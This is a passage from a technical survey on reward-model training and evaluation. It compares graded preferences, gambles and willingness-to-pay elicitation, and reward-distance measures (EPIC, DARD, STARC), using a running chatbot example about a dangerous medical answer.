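where s is the gap in learned scores and σ is the logistic function from the Bradley-Terry model. Suppose the positive thresholds are 0.5, 2 and 4, and the gap is 5. The annotator gives the top grade with probability 1 − σ(4 − 5), or 73%, the next grade 22% of the time, and a lower one 5% of the time. Training adjusts the scores and thresholds together to make the recorded grades as probable as possible.

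This model predicts the strength of preferences better than the hand-set methods. On 448 test comparisons from HelpSteer2, it predicted the exact grade 29.7% of the time and came within one grade 72.5% of the time. When Afsharrad and colleagues fitted thresholds to reward models already trained with the hand-set methods, the best model predicted the exact grade 16.1% of the time, barely more than the 14% expected from choosing one of seven grades at random. The advantage was less consistent on ordinary tests of pairwise accuracy, where the version with symmetric thresholds had the highest average in 7 of 12 combinations of benchmark, dataset and language model.

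Afsharrad and colleagues also report that the average size of the reward model's mistakes fell by 87% compared with standard Bradley-Terry training, from 3.8 points to 0.5. This figure is hard to interpret because the two reward models may use different scales. The paper proves that if a solution puts every training example in the right interval, multiplying all the scores and thresholds by a number above 1 always lowers the loss. Afsharrad and colleagues therefore add a penalty on large thresholds, which also keeps the scores small. Some of the 87% reduction may come from this smaller scale. The number of mistakes, which does not depend on the scale, fell by 35%.

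#### Why grades are not equal units

Grades put preferences in order of strength, but "significantly better" need not be three times as strong as "slightly better". Learned thresholds improve on numbering the grades from 1 to 3 because they allow the intervals to differ in width. But the model estimates those widths from how much annotators' grades overlap, so the widths depend on the annotators' consistency, just as Bradley-Terry gaps do.

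The top grade also has no upper limit. With the thresholds above, a gap of 10 gets the top grade 99.8% of the time, and a gap of 99 almost always does. An annotator would probably call B "significantly better" than both a useless reply and D, and the data would then not distinguish the harm of a wasted minute from that of a stay in hospital.

In *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) train a reward model that gives each response a probability for every rating from 1 to 9. They call the ratings ordinal but average them to get a single score, which treats every step as equal. If A is rated 9, B 8 and D 1, the gamble between A and D beats B whenever the probability of A is above 0.875, instead of 0.99. The reward model did well on four benchmarks, but they test the order of responses and could not detect this error.

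Liu and colleagues suggest giving grades a precise meaning in another way, by telling annotators that "slightly better" means 75% of the population would prefer the response. This makes grades comparable between annotators, and in their experiments finer grades improved accuracy. But the grades then measure how many people would prefer a response, so an annotator who follows the instructions should give the spelling error and the medical error the same grade.

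Grades are still useful for detecting cardinal error. If annotators call A slightly better than B, and B significantly better than D, that alone contradicts the learned scores, which make the two gaps equal. An ordering of gaps can also determine magnitudes, because it lets the developer divide the scale in half repeatedly. If D is at 0 and A is at 1, an answer that annotators consider as far below A as it is above D lies at 0.5. An answer halfway between that one and A lies at 0.75, the next at 0.875, and so on. B falls between the sixth and seventh answers in this series, which lie at 0.984 and 0.992. The method doesn't rely on people's mistakes, but writing seven answers with the right spacing would be difficult.

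Kaufmann and colleagues apply the same principle without asking for grades. Their method, ResponseRank, ranks comparisons by a sign of preference strength that the developer already has, such as how quickly an annotator chose. Since some annotators are faster than others, it ranks comparisons only within similar groups, such as those by one annotator. Training then widens the learned gaps for higher-ranked comparisons. In simulations, ResponseRank matched the results of Bradley-Terry training while using 61% to 83% of the data, and the benefit disappeared when the researchers shuffled the response times.

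However, the simulations generated response times from the true gaps, and real response times may depend on other things. An annotator can spot a spelling mistake in a second but may need several minutes to check whether two medicines are safe together. Ranking preferences by speed would then put correct spelling above drug safety, even though safety matters far more. Agreement between annotators, which Kaufmann and colleagues also use, has the weakness already described.

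### Offering gambles

The construction of utilities from gambles can also serve as a questionnaire. Health economists use a version called the standard gamble to value states of health. For the medical question, the annotator chooses between B for certain and a gamble between A and D, and the developer changes the probability p of A until the annotator has no preference. *Individual Utilities of Life Satisfaction Reveal Inequality Aversion Unrelated to Political Alignment* sets out the equation that holds at that point, which in this example is

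U(B) = p · U(A) + (1 − p) · U(D).

Suppose the annotator chooses B over the gamble when p is 0.9, because one dangerous answer in ten is far too many. The annotator still chooses B at 0.98 but takes the gamble at 0.995. Further questions narrow the point of indifference to 0.99, which gives B its intended utility of 9.

Most people find it hard to say whether they would accept a 1% risk but refuse a 2% risk, yet here that difference halves the ratio between the two gaps. The study of life satisfaction had a similar problem with utilities close to 1, because rounding could make different values look equal. For its calculations, it therefore defined the unit by the two worst states instead of the worst and the best.

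A developer can make the questions easier by adding an intermediate option. Suppose the chatbot could also refuse to answer, which has an intended utility of 0. The annotator is indifferent between a refusal and a gamble with a 90% chance of A and a 10% chance of D, so the refusal lies at 0.9 on the scale from D to A. The annotator is also indifferent between B and a gamble with a 90% chance of A and a 10% chance of a refusal, so B lies nine-tenths of the way from the refusal to A, at 0.99. If the annotator puts the chance of A 2 percentage points too low in both questions, the estimate for B is 0.986. The same error in a single question comparing B with a gamble between A and D would give an estimate of 0.97.

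Gambles can also compare losses across prompts. The developer might ask whether the annotator would rather have a guaranteed poor limerick instead of a good one, or a small chance of the dangerous answer D instead of B. Under the intended utilities, the poor limerick is 1 unit worse than the good one and D is 99 units worse than B, so the annotator should be indifferent when the chance of D is 1 in 99. This comparison puts both prompts in the same unit, which gambles on each prompt alone cannot do.

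#### How people distort probabilities

The equation assumes that people weigh outcomes by their actual probabilities, but many people overweight small chances and underweight large ones. *Unbiased assessment of disease surveillance utilities* models this with a formula by the economist Drazen Prelec:

w(p) = exp( −(−ln p)^γ ).

Here w(p) is the weight a person gives to an outcome with probability p. The weight equals the probability when γ is 1, and is greater than the probability for small p when γ is between 0 and 1. The table applies the formula to the gamble between A and D, with weight w(p) on A and 1 − w(p) on D.

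| γ | Weight of a 99% chance | Ratio of the B–D gap to the A–B gap implied by indifference at 0.99 | Indifference point of someone who truly places B at 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 99 | 0.99 |
| 0.8 | 0.975 | 39 | 0.9968 |
| 0.65 | 0.951 | 19 | 0.9992 |

With γ at 0.65, the annotator treats a 1% risk of D as if it were about 5%. An annotator whose true value for B is 0.99 would refuse the gamble until the risk fell below about 1 in 1,200. A developer who took that answer literally would conclude that the B–D gap is nearly 1,200 times the A–B gap, instead of 99 times. The error is largest near the ends of the scale, where the most serious mistakes are. Intermediate answers reduce the error by avoiding extreme probabilities.

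People may also give losses more weight than gains. An annotator who thinks of B as the starting point may see A as a gain and D as a loss. If losses count double, the indifference point moves from 0.99 to 0.995, and the implied ratio doubles to 198.

*Debiasing or regularisation?* describes a procedure for correcting such distortions. Researchers first fit a model of a person's choices, with separate terms for the utility of each outcome, the extra weight on losses and the distortion of probabilities. They then keep the utilities and remove the distortions. The procedure requires many more questions per person and assumes that the distortions are mistakes. If someone still wants, on reflection, to give extra weight to a small chance of disaster, the correction removes part of that person's preferences.

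### Asking what people would pay

Whitfill and Slocum ask annotators for prices instead of probabilities. An annotator ranks two responses and enters the most they would pay to get the preferred one instead of the other. If one unit of intended utility is worth a dollar, the annotator would pay up to $1 to get A instead of B, and up to $99 to get B instead of D.

Five annotators, a mix of undergraduates and freelancers with experience of similar work, made more than 25,000 judgements of magnitude. The responses they judged came from Chatbot Arena and a dataset released by the AI company Anthropic. The annotators estimated that naming a price took 6% to 10% longer than simply choosing a response.

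The payments replace choices as the target for training. If w is the payment for moving from response y to response y′, the reward model minimises

( r(x, y′) − r(x, y) − w )².

Whitfill and Slocum prove that training with complete and accurate payments produces the language model the developer most prefers, which comparisons within prompts cannot guarantee. They also define CDPO, a version of DPO that trains the policy directly on payments. All their experiments compare CDPO with ordinary DPO.

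#### Three experiments

The first experiment tests whether payments help to choose between whole language models. Each case involved two models that differed on only three prompts, so annotators could judge them overall. The annotators compared the responses to each prompt, stated their payments, and then said which model they preferred. CDPO gave more weight to the preferred model in 90.3% of 401 cases and DPO in 83.3%, a difference of 7.0 percentage points with a standard error of 1.4. The methods disagreed in only 48 cases, of which CDPO was right in 92% and DPO in 33%. These percentages total more than 100% because either choice counted as right when the annotator had no preference.

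This is the best evidence for the method, because it compares the result with people's choices between models. But annotators who have just put a price on each difference may add up the prices when asked for an overall preference, which would favour CDPO. Whitfill and Slocum also tried several designs in a pilot and expanded this one after it gave promising results, so the advantage may be smaller in a new study.

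The second experiment used a reward model as the ground truth. CDPO received the exact gaps in reward, while DPO received only their signs. CDPO improved the average reward by about 50% more than DPO, and it did better after 2,000 training steps than DPO did after more than 14,000. Whitfill and Slocum conclude that payments would be worthwhile even if a developer could collect only a tenth as many. But human payments are much less accurate than these gaps, so the experiment shows only how valuable perfect magnitudes would be.

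The third experiment trained a language model with seven billion parameters on the real payments. The table shows the results of this experiment and the first.

| Measure | DPO (comparisons) | CDPO (payments) |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the preferred model, all 401 cases | 83.3% | 90.3% |
| Ranked the preferred response higher, held-out pairs | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| The same, weighted by payment | 52.8% | 56.7% |
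| The same, weighted by importance as rated by a language model | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| The same, differences of substance only | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| The same, differences of style only | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Win rate on Arena-Hard, against GPT-4 | 3.8% | 5.9% |

CDPO did better where more was at stake and worse on style. Whitfill and Slocum interpret this as the intended trade-off, since training on payments should concentrate on important differences. The pattern fits that explanation, but the evidence is thin. Both methods ranked held-out pairs only slightly better than chance, and they report no margins of error for this experiment. The style figures equal six-ninths and five-ninths, which suggests there may have been very few style pairs. Arena-Hard has 500 prompts, so the difference in win rates is about ten wins. If the two sets of results were independent, chance would produce a difference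 that large about one time in eight.

The results also changed greatly with the KL coefficient. At 0.01, CDPO ranked 65% of the pairs correctly and DPO 50%. At 0.25, both ranked 34% correctly, which is worse than guessing and casts doubt on the test. CDPO was ahead on the payment-weighted measure at all three coefficients, by 4 to 28 percentage points.

#### Did the payments measure strength?

On held-out data, CDPO's squared error in predicting payments was 56% lower than DPO's. Whitfill and Slocum take this as evidence that payments contain information about strength that Bradley-Terry misses. But CDPO trains on squared error and DPO does not. Even if payment sizes were random, CDPO would learn to predict their average, which would usually give a lower squared error than gaps that DPO learned for another purpose. A fairer test would first rescale DPO's gaps to fit the payments, then check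 whether CDPO is still better at predicting which payments are large.

Whitfill and Slocum also found that the payments cluster more tightly around the middle, with fewer extreme values, than Bradley-Terry's logistic curve would suggest. This is only weak evidence against the model, because Bradley-Terry describes how judgements of the same pair vary, and the payments came from thousands of different pairs.

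The payments were hypothetical, but Whitfill and Slocum cite research suggesting that hypothetical and real payments are not very different. If annotators exaggerated every payment by the same factor, only the unit would change. But the ratios between gaps would change if they exaggerated more for some kinds of improvement than for others. For example, they might name a high price for safety because it seems the responsible answer.

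The method also assumes that utility is linear in money, so that each extra dollar matters equally. This is reasonable for a few dollars but not for large sums. A student might value avoiding a hospital stay 10,000 times as much as getting a better limerick but be unable to pay 10,000 times as much for it, so payments are likely to understate the most serious gaps. Annotators also have to know whose interests to consider. The instructions described the payment as the annotator's own, but someone who will never take the two medicines has no personal reason to pay for a correct answer.

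Whitfill and Slocum combined the five annotators' judgements by dividing each annotator's payments by the standard deviation of that annotator's payments. For a single annotator this changes only the unit, but across annotators it can change the relative importance of prompts. If one annotator judged only medical answers and another only limericks, a poor limerick could count as much as a dangerous answer, as it does when GRPO standardises scores within each prompt. Assigning pairs to annotators at random reduces this problem because each annotator then sees a similar mix. But the annotators did not all use the same scale originally, so the dataset combines payments in money with values relative to a reference improvement, which the researchers set at 1.

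The five annotators judged different pairs, so the training data can't show whether they would have named similar amounts. On a small separate set, they agreed about 67% of the time. If this figure measures agreement on which response was better, and their errors were independent and equally frequent, each annotator was correct about 79% of the time. Whitfill and Slocum do not report how closely the amounts matched.

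### The case for plain comparisons

These difficulties help explain why developers have preferred simple comparisons. Whitfill and Slocum say that earlier researchers avoided cardinal feedback because they expected it to be noisy, inconsistent between annotators and mentally demanding. Kaufmann and colleagues add that people have trouble judging the strength of their own preferences. Someone who can immediately say that A is better than B may have no definite idea how much better, so a precise number would give a false impression of accuracy.

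This is a good reason to keep using comparisons for most of the data, especially if the system uses the scores only for best-of-N, but a weaker reason never to ask about magnitudes. More data can average out random errors in payments or gambles, but more error-free comparisons can't recover the magnitudes they leave out. Rough answers can also reveal a large cardinal error. If an annotator's estimates of the A–B and B–D gaps could each be wrong by a factor of three, the true ratio of 99 could be estimated as anything from 11 to 891. Every value in that range rules out the equal gaps in the learned scores.

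A developer can therefore collect comparisons on a large scale but ask about magnitudes for only a few hundred pairs, chosen to include both serious and trivial errors. Several annotators should judge each of these pairs so the developer can measure how much they disagree about the size of the gap.

### Choosing the intended scale

Two careful methods can give different magnitudes for the same preferences, as the standard gamble and the time trade-off typically do in health economics. In a time trade-off, people say how many years in full health would be as good as a longer period in poor health. Lipman, Brouwer and Attema (2019), in *QALYs without bias?*, used both methods to value three states of health and got significantly different results. When they corrected for how people distort probabilities, give extra weight to losses and may not value all additional years of life equally, the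 differences disappeared. Much of the disagreement in that study seems to have come from the methods and not from what people valued.

Some differences may be real, however, without either answer being a mistake, because a person can dislike risk itself as well as the possible loss. Suppose an annotator would pay $1 for A over B and $99 for B over D, but refuses any gamble with more than a 1 in 500 chance of D. The payments put B at 0.99 on the scale from D to A, and the gambles put it at 0.998. If an attempt at a full answer has a 99.5% chance of success, a system that follows the payments would try, but the annotator would want it to give B.

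For a system that takes such risks, the developer should define the intended utility using gambles, because the system will make choices of that kind. Payments are better for deciding how much to spend on correcting a fault, or for comparing improvements that are certain to happen. In either case, the developer should report the intended utility with the question used to obtain it and any corrections made to the answers. Otherwise, readers could mistake a difference between two ways of asking for an error in the reward model.

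## Measuring error in magnitudes

The mean squared difference between learned scores and intended utilities is almost meaningless, whether the utilities come from human judgements or from a ground-truth reward. For the medical question, the differences are 0 for A, 4 for B and −90 for D, which gives a mean squared error of 2,705. An objective that added 100 to every intended utility would have exactly the intended preferences, but its error would be 10,000. An objective that scored all three answers −23.7 would have an error of only 2,200, although it could not distinguish A from D.

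A small error is not reassuring either. Skalse and colleagues point out that two objectives can assign nearly equal values and still rank answers in opposite orders. Suppose one objective multiplies the intended utilities by 0.001 and another multiplies them by −0.001. Their values differ by at most 0.18 on any answer, but the first ranks A highest and the second ranks D highest.

The unit and zero point of a utility scale are arbitrary, so a useful measure is the error that remains after applying the positive affine transformation a·r + b that brings the learned scores r closest to the intended utilities. "Closest" can refer to the largest error on any outcome or to the average error over all outcomes, and these two choices give very different measures.

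### The largest error and the loss it allows

Suppose that after rescaling, the learned scores lie within e of the intended utility on every outcome. Write û for the rescaled scores and U for the intended utility, so that

|û(y) − U(y)| ≤ e for every outcome y.

The average over a gamble is a weighted average over its outcomes, so û and U also differ by at most e on every gamble. Now suppose the learned scores rate gamble H at least as high as gamble G. Rescaling doesn't change this, so

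U(G) ≤ û(G) + e ≤ û(H) + e ≤ U(H) + 2e.

A system that chooses H over G therefore loses at most 2e. If G is the best gamble available and H is the one the system picks, this loss is the regret. The result holds for any number of outcomes with any probabilities, and for policies, since a policy is a gamble over responses.

In the running example, the best rescaling is 10 × score − 65.5.

| Answer | Intended utility | Rescaled score | Error |
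|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 34.5 | +24.5 |
| B | 9 | −15.5 | −24.5 |
| D | −90 | −65.5 | +24.5 |

No other choice of a and b gives a smaller error. The learned score of B is halfway between those of A and D, and rescaling keeps it there, but B's intended utility is 49 above the midpoint of theirs. Raising B's rescaled score to reduce that error raises the average of the other two scores by the same amount. So e is 24.5, and the system can lose at most 49.

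The system can lose that full amount, 49 units of intended utility, when it chooses between B and an attempt at a full answer that produces A or D with equal probability. The learned scores rate both options at 5, so the system may choose either, but the attempt has an average intended utility of −40 and B has 9. If the probability of A were just above 0.5, the system would always choose the attempt and lose almost as much. A similar gamble exists for any objective that orders the outcomes correctly but has some cardinal error. After the best rescaling, three outcomes have errors of size e that alternate in sign. A gamble between the outer two can match the learned score of the middle one while differing from it by 2e in intended utility.

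The argument extends to training with a KL penalty, because the penalty on a given policy is the same whichever objective the developer uses. But a fixed coefficient λ also fixes the unit, so the developer can adjust only the constant. With the best constant, −43, e rises to 47 and the bound to 94. In the example, the KL-regularised regret with λ = 5 was only 2.9, because the bound covers the worst choice the system could face, which doesn't arise when training starts from the reference policy.

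A more serious difficulty is that e has to cover every outcome, which for a language model means every response it could give. A developer can compute e for a sample, using the best rescaling for that sample, but adding responses can never lower it. A sample can therefore prove that an objective allows large losses, but not that the losses are small. One badly mistaken human judgement can also determine the value of e.

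### What an average can hide

Averages are easier to estimate from a sample. The usual one is the Pearson correlation, ρ, which measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line. To compute it, the developer standardises both sets, as GRPO does within a group, multiplies the two numbers for each outcome, and averages the products. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, convert the correlation into a distance:

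Pearson distance = √((1 − ρ) / 2).

The distance between two sets of numbers is 0 if one is a positive affine transformation of the other, about 0.71 if they are uncorrelated, and 1 if they are perfectly negatively correlated. It equals half the root-mean-square difference between the standardised numbers, so it is a form of squared error that doesn't depend on either set's unit or zero point.

For the medical question, the standardised intended utilities are 0.72, 0.70 and −1.41, and the standardised learned scores are 1.22, 0 and −1.22. The average product of the paired values is 0.87, which gives a distance of 0.25. The table compares this distance with those for the cubed scores and for the two faulty reward models that swap neighbouring answers.

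| Objective | Scores of A, B, D | Kendall's tau | Pearson correlation | Pearson distance | Largest possible loss, 2e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned scores | 10, 5, 0 | 1 | 0.87 | 0.25 | 49 |
| Cubed scores | 1,000, 125, 0 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 86.5 |
| A–B swap | 5, 10, 0 | 0.33 | 0.86 | 0.26 | 50.5 |
| B–D swap | 10, 0, 5 | 0.33 | 0.01 | 0.70 | 99.5 |

The correlation detects differences that the ordinal measures missed. It is far lower for the swap of B and D than for the swap of A and B, and it differs between the learned scores and their cubes. Still, many people would regard 0.87 as a strong correlation, and an objective with that correlation can lose nearly half of the range between the best answer and the worst. The correlation is high because A and D are far apart in both columns, while B, the misplaced answer, contributes nothing to the average because its standardised learned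 score is 0.

Averaging over more prompts can hide the error. If a developer averages the correlation over 100 prompts and it is perfect on the other 99, the average is 0.999, but the system can still lose 49 on the medical question.

The correlation also depends on how the answers are weighted. The figure of 0.87 counts each answer once. The correlation falls to 0.69 when answers are weighted by how often the reference policy gives them, and to 0.47 when they are weighted by how often the policy trained on the learned scores with λ = 5 gives them. But a sample of 50 answers from the trained policy has a 23% chance of containing no D. If it contains only A and B, the correlation is exactly 1, because two points always lie on a line.

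Kaufmann and colleagues propose a variant, the Pearson Distance Correlation, that measures magnitudes separately from order. It takes the absolute gap between the two items in each pair, once by the true utilities and once by the learned scores, and correlates the two sets of gaps. In the medical example, the true gaps for A–B, B–D and A–D are 1, 99 and 100, the learned gaps are 5, 5 and 10, and the correlation is 0.51. Because the measure ignores the direction of each gap, an objective that reversed every preference could still score a perfect 1. Kaufmann and colleagues therefore intend it to complement accuracy.

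### Combining prompts

Each prompt can have its own constant, but all prompts must share one multiplier, as the earlier result on trade-offs between prompts showed. The developer should therefore subtract each prompt's average from both the scores and the intended utilities, pool the results, and compute a single correlation.

Calculating a separate correlation for each prompt would not reveal a wrong multiplier. Suppose the learned scores match the intended utilities exactly on the medical question but are 200 times too large for the three limericks. The correlation is 1 within each prompt, but 0.46 after centring and pooling. The bound also requires a single multiplier for all prompts. If each prompt gets its own, e is 0 for both, yet a system that follows these scores could lose 98 in intended utility by giving D and a good limerick instead of B and a poor one.

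### Rewards spread over several steps

A robot moving an object or a chatbot that looks things up before it answers can earn rewards at many points during a task. At each step, the system is in a state s, takes an action a and moves to a new state s′, and the reward function R(s, a, s′) scores that transition. The return is the sum of these rewards, with the reward at step t multiplied by γ^t, where γ is a discount factor of at most 1. Two reward functions can then differ at every step and still rank all policies the same way.

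Suppose the chatbot can look up the two medicines in a database before answering. The original reward is 0 for the lookup and 10, 9 or −90 for the answer. A developer who wants to encourage lookups adds 20 points for a lookup, then deducts 20 from the reward for the answer that follows. After a lookup, the three answers earn −10, −11 and −110, but the totals are still 10, 9 and −90. Comparing the two reward functions directly would show differences of 20 at both steps, even though every policy's total reward is unchanged.

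This is an example of potential shaping. The developer assigns a potential Φ to every state and defines a new reward

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γ · Φ(s′) − Φ(s).

In the example, the state after a lookup has a potential of 20, all other states have 0, and γ is 1. When the system enters a state, the reward includes that state's potential with a plus sign, and when it leaves, the same potential comes off again. Over T steps, everything cancels except

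γ^T · Φ(final state) − Φ(starting state).

The first term shrinks to zero in a discounted task that never ends, and the developer can make it zero in a task that ends by setting the potential of the final state to zero. The remaining term depends only on where the system starts, which the policy doesn't control, so the average return of every policy changes by the same amount. This preserves the order of policies and the gaps between them. A bonus of 20 for lookups without the later deduction would not be shaping, and could teach the system to look things up repeatedly.

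Another harmless change redistributes reward among the states an action might lead to. If an action succeeds 90% of the time, a reward of 10 in either case has the same average as 11 for success and 1 for failure. Skalse and colleagues cite a theorem that, in a given environment, two reward functions order all policies the same way if and only if they differ only by some combination of shaping, redistribution and multiplication by a positive number.

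A good distance should be zero between such functions even though they look different. A pseudometric is a distance that can be zero between two different things, and *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) gives this property as the reason pseudometrics suit reward functions. The three best-known pseudometrics for reward functions all transform each function into a standard form, remove its unit, and measure the distance between the results.

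### EPIC

Gleave and colleagues introduced Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC) in 2020. Its first step, canonicalisation, removes shaping by replacing each reward with

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[ γ·R(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γ·R(S, A, S′) ].

The capital letters are states and actions that the developer draws independently from chosen distributions, and E is the average over those draws. The first term in the brackets adds the discounted average reward for leaving s′, and the second subtracts the average reward for leaving s. If shaping lowers every reward for leaving s by Φ(s), it lowers their average by the same amount, so subtracting the average cancels Φ(s). The potential of s′ cancels in the same way, and the last term removes any constant.

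The second step computes the Pearson distance between the two canonical rewards over transitions sampled from the coverage distribution. Computing the correlation standardises the rewards, which removes their units, and the distance is between 0 and 1.

One of their examples resembles the choice between B and the risky attempt. An agent crosses a small grid, and two reward functions give it the same best path if it always moves where it intends to. The second function has a cliff beside that path, with a penalty of 4 for falling. If the agent sometimes slips, the best policy under this function takes a detour with a penalty of 1. The two functions would look equivalent to someone who only watched an agent that never slips, but the EPIC distance between them is 0.27.

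EPIC also limits regret. If D is the distance between the true and the learned reward, then the return lost by following the best policy for the learned reward is at most

16 · K · ‖R‖ · D / (1 − γ),

where ‖R‖ is the L2 norm of the true reward, a measure of its overall size. K describes coverage. No transition may be more than K times as likely under either reward's best policy, at any time, as it is in the coverage distribution.

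The formula shows that regret goes to zero as the distance does, but it is too loose to predict regret in practice. If the true reward has a similar size at every step, no policy can lose more than about 2 · ‖R‖ / (1 − γ), and the bound improves on this limit only when D is below 1/(8K). Since K is at least 1, D must be below 1/8 even in the best case. With ten states, four actions and a uniform coverage distribution, K is only guaranteed to be at most 400, and at that value D would have to be below about 0.0003.

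The experiments are more encouraging, with one important exception. Gleave and colleagues had an agent navigate around a wall to a goal and compared several reward functions with the true one. For each reward function, the table gives the EPIC distance from the true reward under two coverage distributions and the true return of policies trained on that function. Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from demonstrations.

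| Reward function | Distance, random actions | Distance, random and expert actions | True return after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.0001 | 0.00004 | −5.2 |
| Learned from reward labels | 0.036 | 0.026 | −5.5 |
| Learned from preference comparisons | 0.069 | 0.057 | −5.6 |
| Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (state only) | 0.57 | 0.40 | −27.3 |
| "Mirage" | 0.017 | 0.40 | −30.4 |

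In the first four rows, a larger distance goes with a lower return, as expected. The researchers designed the Mirage reward function to defeat the measure. It matches the true reward everywhere except near one spot, where it gives a higher reward. An agent acting at random rarely reaches that spot, so Mirage appears closer to the truth than either of the well-behaved learned rewards. A policy trained on Mirage goes to that spot and fails. The distance reveals the error only when the sample also includes an expert's movements, because the mixture of expert and random movements often gets around the wall and then strays from the goal. Similarly, a correlation doesn't reveal an error about a dangerous medical answer if that answer is missing from the sample.

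Gleave and colleagues also tested a simpler measure that correlates the returns of whole episodes. It works when every episode starts in the same state. If starting states vary, shaping adds a different constant to the returns from each one, and the correlation can take almost any value. In one simple control task, this measure gave a distance of 0.56 between two equivalent reward functions, whereas EPIC gave less than 0.001. For a chatbot, the prompt is the starting state, so pooling raw scores across prompts causes the same problem.

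### DARD

EPIC's canonicalisation draws the two states of a transition independently, so it evaluates the reward function on transitions that can't happen. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, give the example of a home robot teleporting across a room. A hand-written reward function may handle such a case sensibly, but a learned one wasn't trained on anything like it, so its output could be arbitrary. Any arbitrary values are then used to calculate the distance.

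Their Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD) replaces the independent draws with a model of how the environment behaves:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[ γ·R(s′, A, S″) − R(s, A, S′) − γ·R(S′, A, S″) ].

Here S′ is a state the system could reach from s, and S″ is one it could reach from s′. The formula still removes shaping, but the transitions it uses are realistic except in the last term, which pairs S′ with S″ even though S″ follows from s′, not S′. The final step is again to compute the Pearson distance. For learned rewards in two simulated tasks, one with several moving agents and one with a robotic arm, DARD was much better than EPIC at predicting how well policies would perform.

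DARD requires a transition model and has no regret guarantee. Skalse and colleagues show that the mismatched last term can cause false alarms. In an environment they construct, two reward functions agree on every possible transition, and so rank all policies identically, but their DARD distance is positive because they disagree on impossible transitions.

### STARC

Standardised Reward Comparison (STARC), which Skalse and colleagues proposed in 2023, is a family of distances with three steps:

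1. Canonicalise each reward with a linear function that removes both shaping and redistribution among next states.
2. Normalise by dividing the result by its norm, a measure of size, which removes the unit.
3. Take a distance between the two normalised rewards.

For the first step, they recommend value-adjusted levelling. The developer picks any fixed policy π, estimates the average return V(s) that it earns from each state, and computes

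c(R)(s, a) = E[ R(s, a, S′) + γ · V(S′) ] − V(s),

where S′ is the state that the environment produces after action a. The result is how much better or worse action a is than what π would earn on average from the same state. For a chatbot that answers each prompt once, V is the average score of its answers to that prompt, so this step reduces to subtracting the prompt's average.

STARC distances limit regret from both sides. Take any change from one policy to another that the learned reward rates at least as high, and let the range be the difference in true return between the best and worst policies. Then

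- every such change loses at most C · range · d, where d is the STARC distance
- some such change loses at least c · range · d.

C and c are positive constants that don't depend on the two reward functions. A small distance is therefore both necessary and sufficient for a small worst-case loss. Any other distance with both properties can differ from a STARC distance only by bounded factors. The distance is zero exactly when the two rewards order all policies the same way. The 2e bound is the counterpart for a one-step task. It covers every change that doesn't lower the learned score, and some change reaches it. In the medical example, the range is 100 and the largest loss is 49.

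On a real task, a developer can't use the guarantee to work out how much return could be lost without knowing the constants as well as d. Estimates of d can also be too high. In a simulated robot-arm task, the estimated distance between the true reward and a shaped version of it was 0.90, although the correct value is 0. A random reward got 1.38, and the exact opposite of the true reward got 1.71 out of a maximum of 2. Skalse and colleagues attribute the error to sampling noise, which always pushes the estimate up. The estimates still put the reward functions in the right order, so they can be used to rank candidates but not to bound their regret.

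They also compared the measures on 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments. The correlation with regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for STARC with the same norm. A better norm raised STARC's correlation to 0.873. The choice of norm could matter more than the choice of method. With norms based on the largest value instead of squares, the correlation for one variant of EPIC fell to 0.052.

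### STARC's criticism of EPIC

Skalse and colleagues argue that EPIC's regret bound measures loss against the wrong quantity, the L2 norm of the true reward, which can be large even when policies differ very little in return. Suppose the norm is 1,000, but the best and worst policies differ by just over 1 point. A policy that loses 1 point has lost nearly everything it could, but that loss is only 0.1% of the norm. EPIC gives no upper bound on the loss relative to the range of returns. It gives no lower bound either, because some pairs of reward functions have a positive EPIC distance but order policies identically in every environment.

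Gleave and colleagues had already conceded the second point and argued that no distance can give a lower bound on regret in arbitrary environments. If the next state is random whatever the system does, all policies earn the same return, so even opposite reward functions cause no regret. STARC avoids this problem by defining each distance for a single environment. Adam Gleave is an author of both papers, so the later one partly revises his own method.

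EPIC's advantage is that a developer can compute it without knowing how the environment behaves, and its bound covers environments the developer has never tested. In the experiment with the wall, the distances still predicted returns after the researchers moved the wall, even though policies trained on the original layout ran into it. Skalse and colleagues reply that a developer can compute a STARC distance by sampling from the new environment, but this requires that environment to be available. EPIC is more suitable for a system that will meet conditions nobody can simulate yet, provided the learned reward gives sensible values on the unusual transitions that EPIC requires.

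### Calibration is a different property

A Bradley-Terry reward model is calibrated if its predicted choice probabilities match the observed frequencies. For example, among comparisons where it gives the favoured response an 80% chance of being chosen, people choose that response 80% of the time. Calibration is easy to confuse with accuracy about the size of the differences between rewards, which is a separate property.

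The learned scores in the medical example predict that people will choose A over B 99.3% of the time, and B over D equally often. If annotators choose at those rates, the reward model is perfectly calibrated, but relying on it can still lose 49 on a gamble. The intended utilities, used as scores, would predict only 73% for A over B, 26 percentage points too low, so an objective with exactly the right gaps can be badly calibrated.

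Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Preference Learning*, measured the calibration of Bradley-Terry reward models on RewardBench 2. They used the Plackett–Luce model, an extension of Bradley-Terry to more than two items, to turn the scores of each prompt's four responses into probabilities that each response is the correct one. They then sorted the predictions into ten bins by size and computed

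expected calibration error = Σ (share of predictions in the bin) · |observed frequency − average prediction|.

They left out the questions with several right answers, which don't fit this scheme, and two reward models whose training gives their scores a different meaning.

Well-calibrated reward models also tended to be accurate. This relation was strongest for prompts testing safety and the ability to spot off-topic responses, and weakest for those testing mathematics and precise instruction following. Thies and colleagues suggest that quality in the first two categories comes in degrees, whereas a small slip can make a mathematical answer entirely wrong, so confidence is a poorer guide in mathematics. They conclude that calibration measures an aspect of quality that accuracy doesn't, but leave open whether poor calibration harms later training.

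The results don't measure cardinal error as this section uses the term, because the labels record only which response is correct, not how much worse each wrong response is. A reward model can even have a low calibration error without ranking the responses correctly. If it gave all four responses the same score, it would predict a 25% chance of being correct for each, and its calibration error would be zero because exactly a quarter of the responses are correct.

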